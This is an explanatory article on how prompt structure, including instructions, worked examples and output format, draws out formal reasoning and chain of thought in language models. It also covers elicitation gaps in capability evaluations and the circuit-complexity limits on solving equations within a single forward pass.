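# Prompt structure and the elicitation of formal reasoning in language models

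## Prompts, formal reasoning and latent ability: the basic ideas

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and the prompt is the text a user gives it to continue. The same question can appear in a prompt on its own, after a few solved examples, or with an instruction to write equations before answering. Prompt structure is everything in the prompt except the problem itself, namely the order, wording, examples and required output format. Changing this structure can move a model from a quick answer to formal reasoning, where the model names the quantities in the problem, writes down how they relate and derives the result. Changing the prompt is therefore an easy way to get better answers. But the effect also complicates testing, because a model that fails a question under one prompt may get it right under another, which leaves it unclear what the failure showed about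 the model.

### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, takes the text so far and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. An answer of two hundred tokens therefore takes about two hundred forward passes, and the input to each pass includes everything the model has already written.

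The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of training for general readers. In pre-training, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights (the numerical strengths of the connections inside it) to improve its predictions. This produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. A base model given a question may well continue with a second question, because lists of questions are common in the text it learned from. Post-training then refines the base model with methods that include fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The assistants that the public uses have gone through both stages.

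A prompt, by contrast, leaves the weights alone. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, fixed the vocabulary for this. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction in ordinary language and no solved examples. A one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt adds several. For GPT-3 that typically meant between ten and a hundred, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens the model could take in at once. He-Yueya, Poesia and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Math Word Problems by Combining Language Models With Symbolic Solvers*, give the scheme in symbols. If x is a problem and y its solution, a few-shot prompt with k examples is

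p = (x₁, y₁) ∥ (x₂, y₂) ∥ … ∥ (xₖ, yₖ)

where ∥ means that one piece of text follows directly on another. The new problem goes at the end, and the model continues the whole string with a solution of its own. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats this as a form of pattern completion, which is a good way to think of it: after several problems with solutions of a certain kind, the likeliest continuation is another solution of that kind.

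A worked example, which is a solved problem included in the prompt, shows the model both the task and the kind of solution the user wants. Without one, the task can be unclear even to a person. Brown and colleagues cite a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, which does not specify the table's content or format. Producing the wrong kind of table is a compliance error, a failure to follow the required method or convention, while not knowing the records is a competence error, a failure to solve the problem. A test that marks only the final output can easily count both as the same failure.

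### One problem, three answers

We will use a short word problem from He-Yueya and colleagues as an example. Mario and Luigi together have 10 years of soccer experience, and Luigi has 3 more years than Mario. How many years does Mario have?

A model can reply with only a number. It may give the correct answer, 3.5, or it may give 7, an easy mistake that is the result of 10 minus 3. Either way, the reader sees no working and cannot tell a lucky guess from a sound calculation.

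The model can also write a chain of arithmetic steps, subtracting Luigi's extra 3 years from the total (10 − 3 = 7) and halving the rest (7 ÷ 2 = 3.5). Anyone can check these operations, but the steps omit the reason for them, which is that without the extra 3 years the two men would have equal amounts. If the model had halved first and then subtracted (10 ÷ 2 = 5, then 5 − 3 = 2), the chain would look just as orderly and its arithmetic would be correct, but the answer would be wrong.

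Or it can write equations. Let a be Mario's years and b Luigi's. Then

a + b = 10
b = a + 3

Substituting the second equation into the first gives a + (a + 3) = 10, so 2a = 7 and a = 3.5. Luigi has 6.5 years, and the two numbers add up to 10. Each equation translates one statement in the problem, so a reader can check the translation before solving the equations.

Formal reasoning names its quantities and assumptions, states the relations between them and derives the answer by explicit rules. The equations clearly qualify, and the bare number does not. The arithmetic falls somewhere in between because it leaves out the point about equal amounts. Stating that point in ordinary words would have been enough, since formal reasoning does not require algebraic symbols. Loose narration, such as "Luigi has rather more experience, so Mario must have a little under half of the ten years, say 4", may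 sound reasonable, but it does not qualify because no stated rule leads to the 4.

To get the equations, He-Yueya and colleagues open their prompt with a sentence about solving problems "in a careful, formal manner". They then give rules, including that each quantity has only one name and that no equation may contain a variable the solution has not yet introduced. Worked examples in the same form follow the rules. The wording, rules and examples are all part of the prompt's structure.

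### Chain of thought and reasoning models

A model's chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps it writes before its answer. The term comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which compares two prompts. Both contain the same example problem, in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, followed by the same new problem. In the standard prompt, the example's solution gives only the answer, 11. In the chain-of-thought prompt, the solution first works out that the 2 cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11, then gives the answer. Wei and colleagues preferred "chain of thought" to "explanation" partly because explanations usually come after an answer.

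A chain of thought need not be formal. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model solving a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it drowns. The model considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, then chooses coffee beans because they fit best. This is a sensible way to solve a riddle, but it is closer to loose narration than to a derivation.

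The model that solved the riddle was a reasoning model. Such models have learned, usually through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought without being prompted to. In mathematics and programming, a program can check answers, so developers can reward correct ones, and the model learns to write the kind of steps that lead to them. Training therefore builds in some of the behavior that users once had to elicit through the prompt.

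Until about 2020, developers usually adapted a language model to a new task by fine-tuning it on thousands of examples or more. GPT-3 made a handful of examples in the prompt a serious alternative. The idea of intermediate steps is older than GPT-3. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces it to earlier systems that generated arithmetic steps in natural language, and to others that used formal languages. Prompts that require equations are in that respect a return to an older line of work. In 2022, Wei and colleagues put the steps into the worked examples, and Kojima and colleagues replaced the examples with the phrase "Let's think step by step", which made chain of thought available zero-shot. Reasoning models followed from 2024, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and then DeepSeek-R1. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan (2025) complain that developers stopped describing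 the technique as prompting once they had built it into training. They are arguing for the standing of their field, and the new training methods were a real addition, but they are right that reasoning models developed from chain-of-thought prompting. By May 2026, the leading models came with a setting that turns reasoning on or off, as Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) point out in *Frontier Lag*.

### Decomposition and whole-system equations

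Decomposition means splitting a problem into sub-problems, solving each and combining the results. In a simple example from Wei and colleagues, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The first sub-problem is how many apples remain after lunch (23 − 20 = 3), and the second is how many there are after the purchase (3 + 6 = 9). Each sub-problem starts from numbers that are already known, so the model can finish it before going on to the next. A prompt can elicit decomposition by including worked examples that are split up in the same way, or by instructing the model to list the sub-problems first. The user can also send the sub-problems one at a time. The result is a procedural formulation, which is a list of operations to carry out in order.

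Whole-system equations are a set of equations that covers every unknown in a problem and is solved together. This formulation is declarative, meaning that it states what must be true and leaves the solving for later. He-Yueya and colleagues use the line a = b + 1 to explain how an equation differs from program code. In Python, the line computes a and works only if b already has a value, whereas the equation holds even if b is unknown. In the problem of the two soccer players, both a and b are unknown at the start, and neither equation yields a number without the other. The model can solve the equations itself or pass them to a symbolic solver, a conventional program that solves equations or logical constraints exactly.

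Decomposition and whole-system equations overlap. A model can build a system of equations one sentence at a time, which breaks the translation into steps, and a sub-problem can need equations of its own. The two structures differ in when the model computes values. In decomposition, it computes a value at every step and relies on it in later steps, whereas with whole-system equations it solves for the unknowns only after writing down the complete problem.

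### Elicitation and latent capability

Suppose a model, with no change to its weights, answers 7 to the soccer problem when the prompt allows only a number, and 3.5 when the prompt requires equations. We would naturally say that the model could solve the problem all along, and that the first prompt hid this. A latent capability is an ability that a model has but does not show under the prompt or test in use. Elicitation is getting the model to show that ability, through prompting, tools or light training. The techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, include prompts that encourage the model to break tasks into parts, access to a Python interpreter, and generating several answers and choosing the best.

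Official definitions are a little wider. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), describes elicitation as "unlocking or enhancing" a model's abilities after training in order to measure them. Enhancing may include giving a model an ability it lacked, which is teaching. Brown and colleagues had already left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the examples in a prompt or recognised patterns from its training.

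One way to make latent capability measurable is to ask each question in several wordings. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) defines two scores on this basis:

A_any = the share of questions the model answers correctly under at least one wording
A_strict = the share it answers correctly under every wording

The paper treats A_any as the model's latent maximum and A_strict as its reliable capability. An ordinary test score, which comes from one wording, lies between them if that wording is in the set. A_any tends to overstate ability. A program that guessed at random on four-option questions, independently for each of ten wordings, would have an expected A_any of 1 − (3/4)¹⁰, or about 94 per cent. A_any is better read as an upper limit on what rewording could bring out than as a measure of what the model knows.

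The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score under a given test set-up and the best score it can reach within a stated budget. Write S(c) for the score under set-up c, and let C be all the set-ups that the budget allows, whether the budget counts staff time, computing or further training. For a test with set-up c₀,

gap = max S(c) over all c in C, minus S(c₀)

The definition has to include the budget, because otherwise there is always another prompt to try, and unlimited training would turn the model into a different one. Evaluators can't try everything in C either, so in practice they use the best known score as an estimate of the maximum. This estimate is too low if a better prompt exists, and it can be too high if the best prompt scored well by chance on the particular test questions. The *autonomy evals guide* from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems,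 includes advice on estimating capabilities when the best known score may differ from the maximum.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that developers and regulators use capability evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to release, and businesses use them to judge whether it can take over a task. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes assessments that check a model for capabilities specified in advance and inform the decisions that follow. For these purposes, a score has to indicate what the model can do. But every score is obtained under a particular prompt, and Bengio and colleagues accordingly define capabilities as what a system can do "in specific conditions". Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a claim about capability that omits how the tester elicited it "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". They imagine a medical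 study that tests a small model with its reasoning off and no tools, then reports that language models fail at diagnosis. The study's results may be accurate, but its conclusion covers many models and set-ups that it didn't test.

No single prompt is right for every evaluation, because evaluators want different things from a test. To find out whether a particular prompt suits one model better than another, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises holding prompts and settings constant. To find the most a model can do, evaluators may have to adapt the prompt to the model over several rounds, and should then record each change and its effect. To find out how a product will perform for its customers, evaluators should use prompts like the ones customers write, even when a better prompt is available.

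## How a prompt changes the way a model reasons

A language model gives a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt, and a chain of thought followed by an answer is one such continuation. Because many different chains can end in the same answer, the probability of that answer is a sum:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(chain | prompt) × P(answer | chain, prompt)

The sum includes every chain the model could write, even the empty one, where the answer comes immediately. P(chain | prompt) is the probability that the model writes a particular chain after this prompt, and P(answer | chain, prompt) is the probability of the answer given both the prompt and that chain.

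Suppose a model solves the soccer problem 30 per cent of the time when it answers at once and 90 per cent of the time when it writes out steps. If the bare question leads it to write steps in 20 per cent of its replies, its overall accuracy is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. A prompt that raises that share to 95 per cent lifts accuracy to 0.87, although the model is no better at either way of answering. A prompt therefore helps only if the chains it favours lead to the right answer more often than the chains they replace, and it can do little for a model that already writes such chains unasked.

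*Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that wording works mainly through the chain of thought. The researchers gave mathematics questions to 29 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and asked for only the final answer, in several wordings. Some wordings led a model to write out its working anyway far more often than others did, and its accuracy rose with the share of long replies. The researchers then prevented this reasoning by writing the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stopping the model after 16 tokens. Accuracy stayed between 22.8 and 25.1 per cent under all six wordings. A prompt can still affect the answer directly. Including five example questions with only their final answers raised this forced accuracy by 2.87 points on GSM8K, a test of grade-school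 word problems, but this gain is small compared with the effects that work through the chain.

### Instructions

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that adding one sentence, "Let's think step by step", can make a model much more accurate. On text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, the sentence raised accuracy from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems with several steps, and from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on GSM8K. The method uses two calls to the model, which correspond to the two factors in the formula. The first call puts the sentence at the start of the model's answer, and the model continues it with a chain. The second call adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" to the finished chain, and the model completes it with the answer.

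Kojima and colleagues compared sixteen prompt wordings on MultiArith. The single word "First," scored 77.3 per cent, almost as much as "Let's think step by step", whereas "Let's think" scored only 57.5. "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5, slightly less than no instruction at all. "First," gives no advice about how to reason, but lists of steps often begin with it, so its success is easier to explain as the model continuing a pattern than as the model following advice to be careful.

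Each of these scores comes from one chain per question, because Kojima and colleagues always took the most probable next token. Self-consistency, which samples many chains and keeps the most common final answer, better approximates the sum over all chains. With the same instruction and Google's PaLM 540B, it raised the GSM8K score from 43.0 to 70.1 per cent. On many questions, the right answer was evidently more probable across all chains than the single chain indicated.

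### Worked examples

Worked examples show the model a chain of reasoning instead of asking for one. Wei and colleagues wrote out the steps for eight problems and used the same eight on four of their five arithmetic tests. The examples raised PaLM 540B's score on GSM8K from 17.9 to 56.9 per cent, and the largest GPT-3 model's from 15.6 to 46.9. They did not help with single-step problems, and PaLM scored 94.1 per cent on the easiest set with or without them. Most models with fewer than ten billion parameters did worse with the examples than without them. The prompt made these models more likely to write chains, as intended, but the chains were fluent without making sense, so they rarely led to the right answer.

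The style of the examples mattered less than whether they matched the task. Three people wrote reasoning chains for the same problems, and Google's LaMDA 137B scored 14.3, 15.5 and 17.6 per cent on GSM8K with their versions, against 6.5 per cent without chains. When Kojima and colleagues put commonsense examples before the MultiArith problems, the score was 27.0 per cent, compared with 88.2 per cent for arithmetic examples. On an algebra test, the same commonsense examples came closer to the score for matching examples (31.9 against 39.0 per cent), probably because the commonsense examples and the test were both multiple choice.

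Examples can also suppress a chain of thought, and more reliably than an instruction can. When Ariel and colleagues told their models not to show any working "under any circumstances", a third of the replies on GSM8K were still long. Five examples with answers but no working cut the share of long replies from 43.7 to 4.0 per cent.

To find out which feature of a chain produces the gain, Wei and colleagues then gave LaMDA 137B three altered versions of their worked examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four sets of word problems, of which GSM8K needs the most steps.

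| What the worked examples contain | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 29.5 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| Chain of thought, then answer | 14.3 | 36.7 | 46.6 | 57.9 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 35.1 | 45.9 | 50.1 |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 28.0 | 39.4 | 41.3 |
| Answer, then chain of thought | 6.1 | 30.7 | 38.6 | 43.6 |

The equation-only prompt tests whether a chain of thought helps only because it produces the expression to calculate. That does not explain the results on GSM8K, where the equation alone brought no gain. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25 per cent more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 * 0.25) = 6. It treated the 20 minutes as points and also miscalculated the expression, which equals 9 and happens to give the right answer. With a chain of thought, the model worked out the second score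 (4 × 1.25 = 5) and then the total. On SVAMP and ASDiv, however, the equation alone recovered most of the gain, so the GSM8K result shows that LaMDA could not translate a longer story into one expression in a single step, not that equations are useless. The equations were also single expressions without named unknowns, which makes them very different from whole-system equations.

The dots were used to test whether extra computation is enough. Each example contained as many dots as the equation had characters, so the model got additional forward passes before its answer but no useful text to build on. Accuracy was about the same as when the examples gave only the answer, which rules out extra passes alone as the cause, at least for a model that had never learned to use them. Holtzman and Tan point to later work in which models did benefit from extra computation without reasoning in words.

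When the worked examples put the reasoning after the answer, the gain disappeared, since a chain that follows the answer cannot influence it. The examples contain the same chains in either order, so they do not help merely by prompting the model to recall relevant knowledge. The effect was clearest on a task that asks for the last letters of the words in a name, where LaMDA scored 77.5 per cent with the chain before the answer and zero with the chain after it. The simple explanation that remains after all three controls is that the model uses the content of the steps it has already written.

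### Output format, role and tone

A required output format determines whether a model can write out a chain of reasoning, and where the chain goes. If a form puts the answer field above the explanation field, the model answers before it explains, as in the last control, so the explanation should not improve the answer of a model with no hidden reasoning.

Format also affects what a test counts as correct. Kojima and colleagues ran StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, with two phrases for extracting the answer. With one phrase, the step-by-step instruction appeared to raise accuracy from 12.7 to 54.8 per cent. With the other, accuracy fell slightly, from 54.3 to 52.3 per cent. Guessing would get about half the questions right, so the 12.7 per cent almost certainly reflects compliance errors, in which the model's reply did not contain a yes or no where the marking program looked for one.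 The apparent gain of 42 points is therefore very little evidence that the instruction improved reasoning.

The evidence here on role and tone is too thin to settle whether they matter, because it comes from one model and one set of easy problems. "Let's think like a detective step by step" scored 70.3 per cent on MultiArith and "Let's be realistic and think step by step" scored 70.8, both below the 78.7 for the plain "Let's think step by step". "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8, about the same as no instruction. A role can matter if a person in that role would write out a different kind of reasoning, but in these results the gain came from the request for steps, and adding the detective lowered the score.

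### Which tasks gain

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that a chain of thought helps mainly with symbolic tasks, mathematics and logic, although many researchers had expected it to help with almost any kind of reasoning. They analysed 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers and ran 14 models on 20 datasets. In the published comparisons, chains added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average was 56.8 per cent with a chain and 56.1 without. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95 per cent of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's output. The contrast is striking, even though this criterion depends partly on what the model wrote and so identifies mathematical working rather than mathematical subjects.

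To find out why, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. The model first turned the problem into a formal plan, either a Python program for mathematics or a set of logical statements for logic. It then answered straight from the plan, worked through the plan step by step, or passed it to a conventional program. For many datasets and models, most of the gain came from working through the plan rather than just having one, and the conventional program usually executed the plan better than the model did. Sprague and colleagues therefore call chain of thought "a poor (but universal) approximation" to a symbolic solver.

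This explains the pattern across tasks quite well. One of the paper's examples of a non-symbolic question is where on a river you could hold a cup upright and catch water on a sunny day. Answering it requires thinking of a waterfall, with no intermediate values to track. A prompt can easily get a model to write a chain of thought about rivers, but the model is hardly more likely to reach the right answer than it would be without one.

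### Models that reason unasked

All these results depend on using a model that would otherwise have answered with little written reasoning. The instruction made much less difference once developers had trained models to write long chains of reasoning by default.

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) compared three prompting conditions on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They ran the tests in mid-2025 and asked each question 25 times per condition. One prompt told the model to answer directly without explanation or thinking, another said "Think step by step", and the third gave neither instruction and let the model choose its own format.

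Among the five models without built-in reasoning, asking for steps raised average accuracy over direct answers by between 4.4 per cent (GPT-4o-mini, not statistically significant) and 13.5 per cent (Gemini 2.0 Flash). Replies took 35 to 600 per cent longer. The number of questions that a model got right in all 25 trials rose by 10.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.5 but fell by 17.2 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A small loss of consistency is enough to cause such a fall. A model with a 99 per cent chance of answering a question correctly on each trial has a 78 per cent chance of getting all 25 right, but at 95 per cent per trial that chance is only 28 per cent. A prompt that spreads replies over many different chains of reasoning can therefore improve accuracy on hard questions while causing occasional errors on easy ones.

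Meincke and colleagues also tested three reasoning models. Average accuracy rose by 2.9 per cent for o3-mini and 3.1 per cent for o4-mini, but fell by 3.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also lost 13.1 per cent on the all-25 measure. Replies took 20 to 80 per cent (about 10 to 20 seconds) longer, which is too much extra time for little or no gain in accuracy. All eight models now have successors, but the reason for the result still applies, because the successors write a chain of thought whether or not the prompt requests it.

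Some of the shrinkage comes from the comparison itself. Ariel and colleagues found that in 16 of 20 published comparisons, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its supposedly direct answers. Meincke and colleagues likewise only asked for direct answers. The size of the distortion follows from the formula if we sort chains into two kinds. Let C be a model's accuracy with a chain, F its accuracy when reasoning is blocked, and w the share of "direct" replies in which it reasons anyway. Its accuracy on the direct prompt is then wC + (1 − w)F, and the measured gain from a chain is

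C − [wC + (1 − w)F] = (1 − w)(C − F)

Ariel and colleagues tried this on Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model, with its built-in reasoning switched off. When asked for the answer alone, it still gave long replies to 79 per cent of 398 competition mathematics questions. Using a chain of thought added 16.0 points compared with blocking reasoning, so the formula predicts a gain of about 3.4 points compared with only asking for the answer alone. The measured gain was 2.7. This is a good match for a crude formula that uses length as a stand-in for reasoning, though the formula failed on HotpotQA, a test whose answers are often long names. So the chain still helped Qwen4-Max a great deal, but the instruction to write one was almost redundant.

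Users now control how much a model reasons mainly through a setting outside the prompt. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for language models, OpenAI's reasoning models have an effort level that ranges from none to max, and Gemini has a similar thinking level. Ariel and colleagues add that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning turned off.

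An instruction about length can also have opposite effects on the two types of model. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *RCCM*, asked small open models for terse steps instead of full ones. Phi-4 Mini Reasoning, which has learned to reason at length, went from 83 to 98 correct answers out of 120, while Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary chat model, dropped from 88 to 56. A follow-up with a limit of three short lines suggests why. Qwen cut its replies to a median of about four tokens, which left almost no chain of reasoning, while Phi wrote more than 900 tokens and never kept to three lines. In an earlier trial of a request for terse steps, Phi newly got 14 questions right, and on 12 of them its full-length reply had hit the output limit but its shorter one had not. At least part of Phi's gain therefore came from finishing within the limit. When Zhang and Zhang checked whether the replies gave the right answer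 as their final one, the gain was smaller and no longer statistically clear.

### Adding material to the prompt

If asking a model to reason no longer helps much, a prompt can instead tell it how to reason about the specific problem. Two studies from 2026 tried this on formal tasks.

*Less Is More* (Cázares, 2026) used a competition about magmas. A magma is a set with an operation ∗ that combines any two elements into an element of the set, with no further rules. The model is given two equations and must decide whether every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. For example, x ∗ y = y ∗ x does not imply (x ∗ y) ∗ z = x ∗ (y ∗ z), and a single small counterexample proves this. Proving that an implication holds requires an argument that covers all magmas, including infinite ones.

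The main model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. With no added material, it answered 59.75 per cent of 400 hard problems correctly. It was heavily biased towards answering yes, and judged 82.6 per cent of the true implications correctly but only 38.0 per cent of the false ones. Over five weeks, Cázares wrote more than 40 prompts containing tables of counterexamples, rules of thumb and pieces of theory. The longest, at 4,878 bytes, scored 54 per cent on a sample of 50 problems, while one of 385 bytes scored 70 per cent. Three of the four prompts that supplied a mathematical framework produced lower scores than no added material, because the model used the framework to argue plausibly for false implications. A sample of 50 has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the exact ranking is unreliable, but accuracy clearly did not rise steadily with more material.

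Combining good prompts did not help as expected either. With one prompt, the model recognised 58.3 per cent of true implications and 84.6 per cent of false ones. With another, it recognised 79.2 per cent and 65.4 per cent. When Cázares merged the two prompts, the figures were 70.8 per cent and 76.9 per cent, close to the averages for the separate prompts.

The best local result, 79.25 per cent on the 400 problems, came from a prompt that opened with a quick check for equations so restrictive that only a one-element magma satisfies them, such as x = y ∗ z. Such an equation implies every other. On the official test, this prompt scored 55.5 per cent, while a simpler predecessor scored 65.3. The paper gives the changes as −4.3 and +5.6 points, but it subtracts the local baseline. Against the official baseline of 56.3, they are −0.8 and +9.0. The official sample was small (20 problems, according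 to the paper), and the output limit and provider also differed, so the prompt may not account for the whole drop. But the check looks like a weak point. As Cázares describes it, the model looks for a variable that occurs exactly once on one side. The equation x = x ∗ y passes, yet it holds in magmas of any size if x ∗ y always equals x.

Cázares calls the pattern a "single-prompt ceiling". That is a little strong, since one competitor's prompt scored 99.0 per cent on another official set. But the same prompt scored 56.3 per cent on the set just discussed, and only one of the 13 entries with results on both sets exceeded 65 per cent on each. Competitors struggled to write a prompt whose gains carried over to new problems.

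Pandey, Ye and Li (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, tested whether gains from improving a prompt for one model carry over to others. They used a program to improve the prompt for DeepSeek-V3.2. In each round, the program ran the current prompt, then had a language model criticise the errors and write a revised prompt. The final prompt was about twice as long as the initial one and read more like coaching, with specific techniques and warnings about common mistakes. They then compared it on three other models with a simple handwritten prompt and a longer handwritten one that included an instruction to think step by step. One of the two tests was algebra in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. All the scores are multiples of 1/36, which suggests that each test had 36 problems, so the table gives the Lean results out of 36.

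| Model | Simple | Handwritten, with steps | Initial automatic prompt | Final automatic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31 | 35 | 33 | 36 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 18 | 17 | 18 | 22 |
| GLM 5 | 33 | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 19 | 18 | 18 |

The final prompt worked best on DeepSeek, the model on which the program had developed it, and on GPT-5.4-mini. The handwritten prompt did slightly better on the other two models. Pandey and colleagues conclude that good prompts capture habits specific to one model, which is plausible, but most of these gaps are only one or two problems. The four prompts were even closer on the GPQA science questions, at most two problems apart on any model.

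The largest difference in the table is for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which went from 11 problems solved to 19 with the longer handwritten prompt. The instruction to think step by step may not account for the whole gain, because the prompt also told the model which Lean files to import, which proof commands to use and how to lay out the code. A correct proof with a faulty import line does not pass the checker, so the model may have solved some of the eight extra problems only because the prompt prevented such errors.

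### What an instruction can still change

Rewarding correct answers in training teaches a model to reason at length, but doesn't determine how it represents a problem. A reasoning model can treat the soccer problem as arithmetic or as two equations with named unknowns, and training that rewards only the final answer of 3.5 favours neither. A prompt can require a particular representation, such as a set of equations, a Python program or a Lean proof. However, it controls the visible answer more reliably than the chain of thought before it, as Phi's failure to keep to the three-line limit shows.

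A prompt can also change the method a model uses. In the magma study, gpt-oss-120b classified 91.7 per cent of true implications and 34.6 per cent of false ones correctly when given a short hint about one-element magmas. With a prompt that told it to expect false implications, it classified 50.0 per cent of true implications and 88.5 per cent of false ones correctly. Overall accuracy was similar, at 62 per cent with the hint and 70 per cent with the second prompt, but the model was clearly deciding in a different way.

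A prompt can also set the standard of rigour, meaning what the model should accept as a finished solution. If the model finds that the statement it should prove is false, one of the Lean prompts requires it to prove the counterexample and leave the original theorem unaltered and marked "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. An equivalent prompt for a word problem would require the model to name every assumption and check the result against the original conditions. The model can earn a reward for the right number without doing either.

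Finally, a prompt can specify the output, including what the model must produce before it stops. This works only if the output limit leaves enough room. Cázares's best prompt asked the model to search through possible counterexamples before answering no. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, Google's Gemma 4 31B ran out of space during the search and answered yes to every problem. With the same prompt and a limit of 8,192 tokens, it correctly answered 85 per cent of a sample of 20 problems.

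## Why a model must write steps to solve equations

A prompt that allows only the final answer restricts a model far more than a tight output limit does, because the model has to solve the equations in the few forward passes that produce the answer. Those passes can be enough for two equations in two unknowns. They are almost certainly not enough for a large system, however well the developers trained the model, and a model that could solve the system by writing out the steps may do no better than guessing.

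### What one forward pass can do

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, using what the layer below computed for that token and the earlier ones. Components called attention heads select which earlier tokens to use. A layer can process all the tokens in a prompt at the same time, so a longer prompt adds parallel computation without increasing the number of layers (the depth).

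A model's depth limits how many operations it can do in one pass when each needs the result of the one before. Once a result reaches the top layer, no later layer is left to use it in that pass. Solving equations usually requires such a sequence, because eliminating the second unknown uses coefficients that exist only after the first has been eliminated. Checking whether any of a hundred numbers is negative does not, since all the checks can happen at once.

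Writing a token gets around this limit. The token becomes input to the next pass, so even the first layer can use a result that took the whole previous pass to compute. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the result's depth to zero. The rows of dots that Wei and colleagues tested did not help because a dot carries no result into the next pass.

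### TC⁰ and NC¹

Researchers prove results about this limit by comparing a forward pass with a Boolean circuit, a network of simple gates that turns input bits into output bits. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so researchers use a family of circuits, one for each input length n, and study how size and depth grow with n.

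TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the length of the input. The gates can take any number of inputs and include majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Despite their fixed depth, these circuits can add n numbers of n bits each or match the brackets in a long expression.

In NC¹, each gate takes at most two inputs, but the depth may grow in proportion to log n, so doubling the input length adds only a constant number of layers. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Theorists widely believe that some problems in NC¹ are not in TC⁰ (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹), but a proof would need a kind of lower bound that *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) still describes as "a central open problem". The impossibility results for equations below therefore assume that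 TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which is very plausible but unproven.

A single forward pass is a shallow computation. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer of fixed depth that answers without writing steps can solve only problems in TC⁰, a result they build on in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). The proof assumes that the network's numbers have about log n bits of precision, roughly what it needs to tell n positions apart. Real networks use a fixed 16 or 32 bits. Li and colleagues show that with fixed precision, and rounding after every addition, the limit is tighter. The circuits then lack majority gates and cannot determine whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of 1s.

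### Elimination modulo 5

*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies this to systems of m linear equations in m unknowns with exactly one solution. It uses the integers modulo a prime p, where every result is replaced by its remainder after division by p. Modulo 5, for example, 2 + 3 = 0 and 2 × 3 = 1, so dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 3. This helps because there are only p different numbers, and each can be a single token.

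The written solution follows Gaussian elimination, the standard school method of removing one unknown at a time. Take this system modulo 5:

x + y = 3
y + z = 4
x + z = 1

The first round removes x from the third equation by subtracting the first equation from it. This gives −y + z = −2, and because −1 equals 4 and −2 equals 3 modulo 5, the system becomes

x + y = 3
y + z = 4
4y + z = 3

The second round uses y + z = 4 to remove y from the other two equations:

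x + 4z = 4
y + z = 4
2z = 2

Multiplying the last equation by 3 gives z = 1. Then y = 4 − 1 = 3 and x = 4 − 4 = 0, and these values satisfy all three original equations. The coefficient 2 in 2z = 2 depends on the 4 in 4y + z = 3, which the first round produced. In a larger system, elimination creates a longer chain of these dependencies.

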